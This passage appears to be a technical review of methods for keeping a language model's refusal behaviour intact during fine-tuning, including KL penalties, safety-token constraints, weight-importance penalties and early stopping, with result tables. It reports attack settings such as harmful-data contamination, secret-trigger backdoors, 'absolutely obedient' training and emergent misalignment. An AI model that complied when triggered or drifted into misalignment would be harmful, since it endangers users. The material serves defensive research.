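In that experiment, the parent would have assigned low probability to the training answers, so the penalty directly counteracted the training on them. The penalty also reduced misaligned answers to legal questions from 22.7% to 8.7%. The mathematics tutor's owner can't expect the same benefit, because the parent doesn't assign low probability to correct solutions. The penalty can also prevent a model from learning harmless tasks that require very unfamiliar answers.

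### Choosing where to compare the models

A deployer can compare the parent with the model being fine-tuned on prompts that call for refusal. The parent can generate these prompts, as in GR-SAP, and then answer them. The training program compares the two models' output probabilities at each token of those answers.

| Where the models are compared | What the deployer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
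| Task prompts | The parent's logits on the task data | Few or no harmful requests |
| Safety prompts written by the parent | Generated prompts and the parent's logits | Preserves the parent's unsafe answers too |
| Stored safety examples | Examples and logits saved before training | Large files, and the examples have to come from somewhere |

Two older methods from continual learning, in which a model is trained on one task after another, use the first and last of these arrangements. Learning without Forgetting (Li and Hoiem, 2016) trains the new model to reproduce the old model's predictions on the new task's data. Dark Experience Replay (Buzzega et al., 2020) saves examples from the old task with the logits the old model gave them, and trains the new model to reproduce those logits.

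Alssum and colleagues adapted both to safety. Their version of Learning without Forgetting compares the models' final internal states h rather than their predictions:

L = L_task + β E‖h_θ(x) − h_parent(x)‖², with x from the task data.

It needs no safety examples, but it has the same blind spot as a KL penalty on task prompts. Their version of Dark Experience Replay uses

L = L_task + λ E‖f_θ(x) − z‖², with x and z from the stored safety examples,

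where f_θ(x) stands for the new model's logits and z for the parent's saved ones. A deployer without real alignment data could fill the store with generated requests and refusals, although Alssum and colleagues didn't test this.

Squared error on logits is a stricter requirement than KL divergence. If every logit in the new model is 1 higher than in the parent, the two models give identical probabilities and the KL divergence is zero, but the squared error is 1 for every token in the vocabulary. Squared error also weights all tokens equally, so a token the parent would almost never produce counts as much as the first word of a refusal.

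Saved logits take up a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens each need about 26 GB. One way around this is in Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. For each position, they compare only the K tokens the parent considers most likely and treat all the others as one group:

Σ q(v) ln[q(v)/p(v)] + q̄ ln(q̄/p̄),

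where the sum runs over the K tokens, q and p are the parent's and the new model's probabilities, and q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities of everything else. With K = 50, the same 1,000 refusals would need about 30 MB. A deployer who uses LoRA can skip storage altogether and recompute the parent's probabilities as needed.

Guo and colleagues used this loss after fine-tuning, to repair models trained on contaminated data, but one of their results also applies to using it during fine-tuning. The protection depends on the prompt template, the markers and standing instructions that surround a user's request. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.7% of test requests in its chat template and 18.6% in a minimal one. After they repaired a damaged copy using the chat template, the rates were 2.4% and 19.7%. They present the 19.7% as a limit on how robust any repair can be, but it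 is also close to the original model's rate, so the method seems to have copied the parent as designed. When they instead used the same amount of data in the minimal template, the repaired model's harmful response rate in the chat template was 35.6%. A deployer should therefore compute the penalty in the template the product will use.

Matching the parent's probabilities also limits how much generated prompts can help. In GR-SAP, most of the improvement in Llama 3 came from correcting the parent's unsafe answers. A KL penalty toward the uncorrected parent would preserve those answers along with the refusals. One possible fix is to compute the parent's probabilities with an instruction to refuse added to the prompt, then train the new model to match them without that instruction.

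Results for a KL penalty on safety prompts alone are scarce. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, computed KL(parent‖new) on 100 safety prompts from an existing dataset, but combined it with another technique. If the task gradient would increase the penalty, they remove the component that does so:

g′_task = g_task − (g_task · g_safety / ‖g_safety‖²) g_safety.

Gemma-3-4B-IT was trained to classify film reviews on data in which 25% of the examples were harmful. With both the KL penalty and the removal of gradient conflicts, its harmful response rate was 4.2%, compared with 53.8% after ordinary training. This doesn't show how much the penalty contributed by itself. The cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients was −0.16 when all the data was harmful and 0.02 when none of it was, which suggests that with clean data there would usually be little conflict to remove, and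 the KL penalty would have to preserve most of the safety behavior.

### Constraining the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues designed their 2024 objective to hold the opening of each answer close to the parent without fixing the rest. For a training answer y, let

r_t = ln[p_θ(y_t|x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) / p_parent(y_t|x, y₁ … y_{t−1})],

which measures how much more likely the new model makes the token at position t than the parent did. The loss is

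−Σ (2/β_t) ln σ(β_t r_t), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}).

The constant β_t sets the strength of the constraint at each position. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens.

Each token's gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + e^{β_t r_t}). At the start, r_t is zero and the multiplier is 1, so training proceeds as usual. If a token's probability then rises from 1% to 10%, r_t becomes ln 10. With β_t = 2, the multiplier falls to 2/101, or about 0.02, and the model nearly stops learning that token. With β_t = 0.1, the multiplier is still 0.89. The model can therefore learn the body of an answer almost freely, but its probabilities for the opening tokens, where β_t is larger, can change only a little.

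This method needs only the parent's probabilities for the tokens in the task data, with no harmful prompts and no base model. It resembles a penalty on task prompts in that respect, and it can protect refusal only by limiting how far the openings of ordinary answers shift.

The constraint added little protection when the training data was harmless. Learning-rate warm-up provided nearly all of Llama-2's protection, and ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's harmful response rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The constraint helped more against attacks. After training to make Llama-2 an absolutely obedient agent, its harmful response rate was 8.1% with the constraint and 79.5% without it. When the training data taught it to comply only if a request contained a secret trigger, the rate on requests with the trigger was 10.9% with the constraint and 90.9% without it. The constraint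 also reduced what Llama-2 gained from training on GSM8K, where its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the constraint and to 41.7% without it. These are 2024 results on models from 2023 and early 2024, and the objective did much worse in a 2026 test on newer models, described below.

### Protecting 50 safety tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* constrains particular words rather than particular positions. Its method, PACT, first finds the words that alignment made more likely:

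1. The aligned model answers a set of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these came from the public WildJailbreak dataset.
2. At every position in each answer, the program computes the probability of every token in the vocabulary under the aligned model and under its unaligned base model.
3. It subtracts the base model's probability from the aligned model's and averages the difference over all positions and answers. This gives each token v a score d(v).
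4. It keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores.

The ten highest-ranked tokens for Qwen were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of these are ordinary words common in refusals, but few express refusal by themselves.

PACT therefore needs the base model and a set of harmful requests, as well as the parent. A public list or the parent can supply the requests, but a deployer can't generate the base model if it is missing. Using another model's token list would be risky. The top-ten lists for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B share eight tokens, but only "I" appears in the top ten of all four models in the paper.

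#### Do these tokens control refusal?

To test this, the researchers changed the token logits while Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, answered harmful prompts. With the logits unchanged, 33.5% of the attacks succeeded.

| Change to 50 tokens | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to each logit | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Prevent the model from using them | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The paper concludes that safe behavior depends strongly on these tokens, but the two rows don't support that equally well. Blocking all 50 tokens raised the rate by only eight points, so the model could usually still avoid a harmful answer by using other words. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against an unchanged token by about 148. Doing this to commas and words like "or" at every step could easily produce nonsense, which a judge would probably count as safe, and the paper doesn't report whether the answers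 still made sense. The test also used a model without safety training, so it doesn't directly show what an aligned model relies on.

#### The weighted penalty

During fine-tuning, PACT compares the new model with the parent at each position of the training answers, using only the 50 tokens. It weights the parent's probabilities by the scores:

q(v) = p_parent(v) d(v) / Σ p_parent(u) d(u).

The penalty at each position is KL(q‖p_θ) over the 50 tokens. The researchers multiply its average by λ = 3 and add the result to the ordinary loss. The weights apply to the parent's probabilities but not to the new model's, so the penalty isn't zero even before training begins. Suppose "I" and "cannot" are the only safety tokens, the parent gives them equal probability, and their scores are 0.2 and 0.1. The target is then two-thirds "I" and one-third "cannot", and the penalty pushes the model toward "I"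 from the first step. PACT therefore does slightly more than keep the model close to its parent, which may help explain why some of its models had lower harmful response rates than their parents.

The paper describes restricting the new model's probabilities to the same 50 tokens, but its formula doesn't specify whether they are rescaled to sum to one. If they are, the penalty would not change even if the total probability of the safety tokens fell from 0.9 to 0.09, as long as their proportions stayed the same.

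#### The correction for harmful prefixes

A parent model is a poor guide in the middle of a harmful answer. After several words of compliance, it tends to continue, so its probabilities there can favor the very behavior the penalty should prevent. PACT corrects for this by running the parent a second time with the user's request removed, so that it has only the answer so far. It then mixes the two sets of logits:

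z_mix = (1 − c) z_with request + c z_without request.

The coefficient c depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the safety tokens. For each model, the program counts how many of the 50 tokens it takes to cover 90% of their combined probability, and divides by 50. It then takes the new model's fraction, subtracts the fraction for the parent without the request, and applies σ to the difference. A new model influenced by harmful text is expected to be less certain which safety token to use, so c should rise.

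The difference always lies between −1 and 1, so c stays between 0.27 and 0.73, and c is 0.5 when the two results are equal. If the new model needs 20 tokens and the parent 5, c is only 0.57. The formula therefore works more like a roughly even average at every early position than like the gate the paper describes, which opens for harmful examples. After a set number of tokens, the correction fades.

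The correction matters more than the choice of tokens. The researchers added one component at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles (a task called AG News), with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. They tested the result on HarmBench:

| Penalty | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| With weights for each token | 51.5% |
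| With the correction for harmful prefixes | 10.5% |
| With the correction fading at later positions | 13.5% |

Switching from the whole vocabulary to 50 tokens lowered the rate by four points, while the correction lowered it by 41. The paper didn't test the correction with a whole-vocabulary penalty, so a deployer without the base model can't tell whether that simpler combination would work nearly as well.

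#### Results and remaining harm

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks, each with 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. SST-2 is a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The methods Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict how the weights change.

| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Harmful, trained on GSM8K | Harmful, trained on SST-2 | Harmful, trained on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
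| Parent, before training | 56.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Early-token objective | 56.0% | 80.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7% | 44.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| AsFT | 80.5% | 48.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 20.5% | 13.5% |

The harmful response rates are again from HarmBench. PACT had the lowest rate on all three tasks and lost less than a point of accuracy on GSM8K. The model trained on GSM8K with the early-token objective learned no mathematics and still answered 80% of the harmful requests.

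PACT's rates are still two to four times the parent's. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, its rates were 5.8% to 9.3%, compared with 1.6% for the parent. Results also varied by model. After GSM8K training with the same share of harmful data, the HarmBench rate was 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B-it, whose parent scored zero, and zero for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parent scored 9.5%. A model that answers fewer harmful requests than its parent may also refuse more harmless ones, but the paper does not test for over-refusal.

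There is less evidence for deployers with clean data. The paper's only comparison without harmful examples used AG News, where ordinary training barely changed Qwen's harmful response rate (from 7.0% to 8.0%). The rate with PACT was 6.0%, so PACT did not harm refusal, but there was almost no damage to prevent. PACT's penalty also uses only the training examples, which include harmful requests only when the data is contaminated. With clean data, PACT may therefore have the same blind spot as any other penalty on task prompts.

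On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary training and used 34 GB of memory instead of 19 GB. The extra 15 GB is about the size of a second copy of the model, so switching the LoRA addition off to compute the parent's probabilities, then back on, might save most of it.

### Harmful answers that begin with a refusal

A model can open with a caution and then comply. For example, an answer that starts "I can provide this, but only for educational purposes" contains five of Qwen's top ten safety tokens but might still give full instructions.

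In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in a badly damaged model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful examples about cyberattacks, then gave it 110 harmful requests. The probability of opening with a refusal was above 0.9 for 32 requests, but in 22 of those the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content anyway. The probability was between 0.6 and 0.9 for another 68 requests, and the same thing happened in 52 of them. A method that checked only the opening of each answer would have rated this model as fairly safe.

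Their own method, SafeHold, combines a KL penalty with training on complete refusals. It uses only eight harmful prompts, from a public list. At the first token of the answer, it computes KL(new‖parent) over the whole vocabulary. It also trains the model to produce one fixed refusal of two sentences for all eight prompts. Tian and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful examples, with no harmless data at all, and averaged the harmful response rate over three tests of malicious coding requests:

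| Added to ordinary training | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% |
| KL penalty on the first token | 71.9% |
| KL penalty and the first word of the refusal | 61.7% |
| The full refusal, without the KL penalty | 43.3% |
| KL penalty and the full refusal | 23.1% |

The first-token penalty helped, but most of the protection came from the later words of the refusal. The parent models averaged 52.0% on these tests, so the full method made the models safer than they were at the start. It did not increase over-refusal, which averaged 2.7%, compared with 4.3% for the parents.

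These results depend heavily on the settings. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the average rate was 34.8% with the chosen weight on the refusal loss, 69.7% with half that weight and 59.2% with twice that weight. The chosen weight gave the lowest average for all five models on the same tests that produced the main result, so a deployer with a different model would probably do worse without some tuning. An all-harmful dataset is also very different from what most deployers have.

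PACT applies its penalty at every position, so it should be less vulnerable to late compliance than a first-token penalty. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* partly tests this by adding adversarial prompts that began with "I'm sorry, I can't help you" to the contaminated data and training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it. The HarmBench rate was 5.5%, compared with 1.5% when the same prompts had no such opening and 95.0% after ordinary training. This result is encouraging but covers only one model and one task.

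PACT builds its token list from English refusals, so the penalty may also do little for refusals in other languages. The list has no particular connection to honesty either, since a response that invents a court case need not use words like "cannot" or "assist" unusually often or rarely.

### Training again without the penalty

Soligo et al. (2026), as summarized by Kaczér and colleagues, found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after a small amount of further training without the penalty. They argue that a model learns general misalignment more easily than misalignment in one narrow area, because the general solution takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. The penalty forces the model into the narrow solution, and once the penalty is removed, training moves the model toward the general one.

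The finding concerns models trained on harmful answers, and a model trained on clean mathematics may have no such tendency that could return. But many deployers fine-tune more than once, for instance to add a month of new examples. If the original data might have been contaminated, they should use the penalty in every later run and keep comparing the model with the original parent. If they use last month's model as the new reference, the penalty will preserve any damage that model already has.

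## Limiting how far the weights can move

A deployer who has the parent's weights can limit how far the fine-tuned weights move from them, instead of comparing output probabilities on chosen prompts. This limit affects the answers to every prompt. But the distance the weights have moved is a poor measure of how much behavior has changed, so most of these methods first estimate which weight changes affect refusal, usually from examples of refusal.

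### The plain squared penalty

The simplest version adds the squared distance from the parent to the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_i,parent)²,

where the sum runs over every weight i and λ sets the strength. It needs no data beyond the task examples. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on Dolly, the harmful response rate was 14.4% with the penalty and 16.0% without it. After training on Alpaca, it was 18.5% either way. The models with the penalty also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions (3.81 against 4.46 for Dolly, on a scale from 1 to 10).

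The penalty treats all weights alike, and it is the same for coordinated changes as for random ones of equal size. Suppose one unit in a network adds up 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by its own weight, and training changes every weight by 0.001. The unit's output moves by about 4.1 if all the changes have the same sign, but typically by about 0.06 if the signs are random. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.002 in both cases. Training produces coordinated changes, so it can alter behavior a great deal while the penalty stays small.

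Refusal is especially vulnerable to weight changes because a small shift in the scores for the first token can turn a refusal into compliance, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. Even random changes seem to damage refusal first. When Kim, Kwak and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, refusal had disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while general performance was declining only slowly.

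### Weighting the penalty by importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies each squared change by that weight's Fisher information F_i:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,parent)².

Suppose two weights each move by 0.2 and λ is 1. If the first has a Fisher value of 10, its penalty is ½ × 10 × 0.04, or 0.2. If the second has a value of 0.1, its penalty is 0.002. The plain penalty would be 0.02 for each. EWC therefore lets the second weight change almost freely as the model learns the task.

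For small weight changes, the full Fisher matrix gives an approximation of the KL divergence between the parent and the new model, and Springer and colleagues use it this way. EWC keeps only one number per weight from that matrix. It is roughly a substitute for a KL penalty on safety prompts that takes less compute, because the deployer processes the prompts only once, before training. However, it requires extra memory. For a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the Fisher values take 16 GB, and full fine-tuning also needs a 16 GB copy of the parent.

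Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, compared the two penalties on BERT, a small language model they had trained to check factual claims. After fine-tuning on a new set of claims, its accuracy on the original claims fell from 86.9% to 78.8% with no penalty, 79.9% with the plain penalty and 82.2% with EWC. Accuracy on the new claims was 87.1%, 86.7% and 85.1%, in the same order, so with EWC the model kept more of the old skill but learned the new one less well. They chose a strength of λ = 10 million after searching between 1 million and 100 million. The right strength depends on the scale of the Fisher values, so a deployer can't simply copy a setting from another model.

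### Estimating importance without the old data

Thorne and Vlachos had the original training data, and Alssum and colleagues had the data with which they had aligned their own models. Most deployers have neither. Fisher information for one weight is

F_i = E[(∂ log p_parent(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²],

where the average runs over prompts x and over answers y that the parent itself would give. The definition doesn't call for the developer's answers at all. If the deployer has suitable harmful requests, samples from the parent are exactly what the formula needs, and the developer's refusals would be the approximation. What the deployer lacks is the developer's mix of requests, and GR-SAP's generated requests or a public list could stand in for it.

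Keeping only the refusals, as a deployer would for replay, distorts the Fisher estimate. Suppose a single weight is the score for refusing over complying. If the parent refuses with probability p, the Fisher value is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for p = 0.6 and 0.001 for p = 0.999. EWC already counts borderline requests about 240 times as heavily as confident refusals. Removing the compliant samples changes the values to (1 − p)², or 0.16 and 0.000001, and raises the ratio to 160,000. The deployer should therefore keep the occasional unsafe sample when estimating importance. This doesn't train the model to give the unsafe answer, because the squared gradient only measures sensitivity. But at p = 0.999, a deployer would need thousands of samples to get enough unsafe ones. Averaging the squared gradient over the parent's likely first tokens, weighted by their probabilities, would be more practical.

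There doesn't seem to be a published test of EWC with Fisher values estimated from refusals the parent generated. The closest evidence comes from related methods that use examples from other sources. *When Safety Routing Breaks* estimates sensitivity from harmful prompts paired with refusals, but uses it to analyze damage rather than prevent it. SafeAnchor, described below, uses 500 public examples, and cutting these to 100 lowered its safety score only from 85.2 to 83.1. A few hundred reasonable examples may well be enough, but neither paper tests the parent's own refusals or EWC's use of a single sensitivity value per weight.

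LoRA usually starts with B at zero, so changing A has no effect on the output and every Fisher value for A is zero. Applying EWC to A and B would therefore leave A unprotected. It is safer to estimate importance for the original weights W and penalize the product BA.

Estimating importance from the task data would remove the need for harmful requests, but it measures something else. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, appear to do this in a method called AlignGuard-LoRA. It splits the LoRA update ΔW into a part ΔW_A that lies in the most sensitive directions and a remainder ΔW_T, then adds

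λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖² + λ_T ‖H^½ ΔW_T‖²

to the loss, along with a penalty on overlap between the parts. H is an optional weighting. The paper defines F from gradients of the task loss, so the directions it finds are the ones that matter most to the task. The researchers did check that movement along them lowers refusal, which suggests some overlap. But a strong penalty there should also obstruct learning.

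Das and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of alignment than with ordinary LoRA, and task scores within a few points of full fine-tuning. Their test, DriftCheck, has 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 safe ones. The safe prompts are questions such as "Who discovered penicillin?", which even a very cautious model would answer, so the test can't detect much over-refusal.

### What one number per weight leaves out

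The full Fisher matrix for 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight and ignores how weights act together. Suppose two weights each have a Fisher value of 10, and the entry that links them is 9.9. If both move by +0.2, the full matrix gives a divergence of about 0.80. If one moves by +0.2 and the other by −0.2, the changes nearly cancel and the divergence is 0.004. The diagonal gives 0.4 in both cases, which underestimates the damaging change by half and overestimates the harmless one by a factor of 100. When thousands of weights move together, the error can be far larger.

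Rotating the coordinates can help. If refusal depends on the sum of two weights, freezing one of them leaves the other free to change the sum. But if the coordinates are the sum and the difference, the deployer can freeze the sum and train the difference. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole layers with a method called WSR-Tune:

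1. Run harmful prompts and their refusals through the parent and record the inputs h that reach each layer.
2. Find the main directions U in which those inputs vary, and rewrite the layer's weights as W̃ = WU.
3. Add up the size of the safety loss's gradient for each entry of W̃ over the same examples.
4. Freeze the 10% of entries with the largest totals and train the others.

They first showed the problem on a version of Llama-2-7B they had trained for safety. The rates below are averages over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusal).

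| Weights frozen during task training | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10%, original coordinates | 34.0% |
| 30%, original coordinates | 21.4% |
| 50%, original coordinates | 18.4% |
| 10%, rotated coordinates | 14.7% |

The advantage was much smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version Meta aligned. Ordinary training on GSM8K gave a harmful response rate of 20.8% and a GSM8K accuracy of 41.2%. Freezing the important weights in the original coordinates lowered these to 9.2% and 40.4%, and rotating first lowered them to 6.9% and 39.0%. Most of the protection came from choosing which weights to freeze, while rotation lowered the harmful response rate by another 2.3 points and accuracy by another 1.4. There was less room for improvement on newer models, where the harmful response rate fell from 9.3% to 5.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 3.6% to 2.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

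The prompts and refusals came from a public dataset. A deployer could instead use the parent model's own refusals, since the method needs only harmful requests, refusals and the weights.

### How a strong penalty blocks the task

Suppose the task loss for one weight is ½(θ − 1)², so the task would move it from 0 to 1. With an EWC penalty, it stops at 1/(1 + λF). For λ = 1, an unimportant weight with a Fisher value of 0.1 moves 91% of the way and an important weight with a value of 10 moves 9%, which is what the deployer wants. If that doesn't protect refusal well enough and the deployer raises λ to 100, the important weight hardly moves, but the unimportant one moves only 9% of the way.

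If EWC's diagonal Fisher estimate misjudges which weights matter for refusal, a deployer may have to choose a penalty so strong that it keeps the model from learning the task, and even then refusal may not be fully protected. This seems to have happened to Alssum and colleagues. EWC reduced the harm from training Llama-2-7B on code, but the model solved only 8.5% of the test problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary training.

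Other constraints have the same problem. *AsFT* takes the weight difference between the aligned model and its unaligned base as a safe direction and penalizes movement at right angles to it. The method needs the base model but no safety examples. When Kim, Won and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful response rate fell from 20.8% to 5.3%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.2% to 19.7%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was four points higher with AsFT than with ordinary training and safety hardly changed, so results on one model are a poor guide to how strong the constraint should be on another.

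### Freezing layers and limiting rank

Freezing whole layers is easier than ranking individual weights. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, SPPFT. It reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmful response rate, averaged over three tasks, from 66.0% to 20.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 54.7%.

A frozen layer can still behave differently, because the layers before it may send it different inputs. If W₀ and h₀ are a layer's original weights and input, the change in its output is approximately

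Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀),

where f is the layer's activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Freezing the layer makes ΔW zero but leaves Δh. Peng and colleagues conclude that limits on weights can't preserve safety without limits on the internal states as well. That goes too far. For a fixed prompt, the internal states change only because some weights changed, so a tight enough limit on every weight would hold the states in place too. The argument does apply to methods that protect only some layers or directions.

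Coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) is a method with two parts. The first part records the inputs X to one matrix in each layer when the parent model refuses harmful prompts. It then projects every weight update ΔW so that ΔW X stays close to zero, which means the layer's response to those inputs hardly changes. The second part uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a model's internal states into many separate features. At every training step, CWAC measures how much the features tied to refusal have changed on a new batch of harmful prompts, and penalizes those changes.

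| Model | Harmful response rate, ordinary training | Harmful response rate, CWAC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 42.2% | 10.1% |

These are averages over film reviews, news articles and GSM8K. Average accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training or slightly better. With ordinary training, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 70.8% on GSM8K here but about 41% in the tests by Qi and colleagues and by Kim, Won and colleagues, so the setups must differ. Each part of CWAC gave substantial protection on its own, and combining them gave the lowest harmful response rates.

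CWAC needs far more data than the other methods. The autoencoder trains on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the parent refuses. If each request and its refusal total 100 tokens, GR-SAP's 19,456 requests would supply about 2 million. A deployer with limited resources could try the weight projection alone, which needs only a set of refused prompts.

LoRA limits the rank of the update but not its size, and even a rank-1 update can change a layer's output by a large amount. Low rank would protect refusal only if refusal depended on more directions than the update could change, and the evidence suggests it depends on few. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that LoRA lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate after Dolly training from 16.0% to 3.7%. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, however, a version of Llama-2-7B had a harmful response rate of 66.0% after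 training on GSM8K with a rank-8 LoRA. They had aligned that model themselves on 10,000 examples, and its refusals may have been more fragile than those of Meta's chat model. Neither experiment varied only the rank, so there is little basis for choosing a lower rank to protect safety.

### Averaging weights over training steps

An exponential moving average keeps a running blend of the weights from successive steps:

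θ̄_t = η θ̄_{t−1} + (1 − η) θ_t,

where θ_t is the model after step t, θ̄_t is the average, and η sets how much of the old average remains. The average starts at the parent. Kim, Kwak and colleagues used this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported harmful response rates of 2.7% after Dolly training and 3.1% after Alpaca training, compared with 16.0% and 18.5% for ordinary training. The method needs no safety data.

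The formula doesn't explain such a large effect. In their comparison of settings, η = 0.25 worked best, but at that value the parent's share of the average, η^t, is only 0.1% after five steps. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the formula only makes each step a quarter shorter. A plausible alternative is that the method pulls the model back toward the original parent at every step. If each step moved the weights by the same amount in the same direction, a 25% pull would keep the model within about three steps of the parent. That would also explain why averaging only once every ten steps gave a rate of 12.7%. Such a pull would amount to a very strong squared penalty. A deployer who follows the printed formula may not get the same protection.

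The averaged models scored 4.33 on MT-Bench after Dolly training and 5.38 after Alpaca training, close to or above the scores from ordinary training. But MT-Bench tests general abilities that the parent model already had, so these scores don't show that the model learned a new task. At η = 0.4, the harmful response rate was zero, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. Jailbreaks also remained effective with averaging. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct complied with 3.1% of plain harmful requests but 70.6% of those from WildJailbreak.

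An exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights lags behind ordinary training because it includes old weights. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) presents a corrected version that removes this lag. For a deployer who wants the fine-tuned model to stay near its parent, the lag may be part of the protection, so the corrected version could be less safe.

Adjusting ordinary training settings can achieve much of the same effect. Kim, Kwak and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and related settings, which lowered the rate after Dolly training from 16.0% to 4.6% without any averaging. Finding those settings took repeated training runs, and a deployer would have to test each one for refusal as well as task performance.

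### Stopping early

Another way to limit how far the weights move is to stop training once the model has learned the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families on 5,400 examples of insecure code. As a control, they trained copies on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences on subjects like deception, power and violence, and another model scored the completions.

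GPT-4o became more misaligned than its control. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three others did in one of the two. For each affected open-model run, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that was not significantly worse than the control.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
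|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The best step ranged from 8 to 36 and varied even between runs of Qwen3-235B, so a deployer has to test checkpoints and can't rely on a fixed number of steps. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe.

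TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs, and early stopping prevented the drop in 11 of them. The exceptions were one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and one of Llama-3.1-70B. At the last safe checkpoint, the DeepSeek model had learned 5.9% of the task and the Llama model had learned none of it. Both models became less truthful as they learned the task, and no checkpoint had learned the task while staying as truthful as before.

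Training on reckless medical advice was even harder. All 12 open models became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the task, and no run kept 90% of the task without misalignment. The sentences test for something close to medical recklessness, so learning the task is nearly the same as failing the test.

Schreiber and Goldstein could not access intermediate checkpoints through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Customers of similar services could try the same if they can change the learning rate.

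None of these experiments measured refusal after training on harmless data, where stopping early may work less well. Qi and colleagues found that most of Llama-2's loss of refusal came in the first ten steps, before a model is likely to have learned much. Stopping early would not prevent that loss, but it could help with late collapses like the one Wang and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B.

### Losses that build up over several rounds of training

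A deployer may train a model on medicine this month and on law the next. Each round might reduce safety by an acceptable amount, but the reductions can add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in a row and measured safety after each. Their score is the average of refusal on HarmBench, accuracy on TruthfulQA and freedom from social bias, so higher is better.

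| Method | Parent | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

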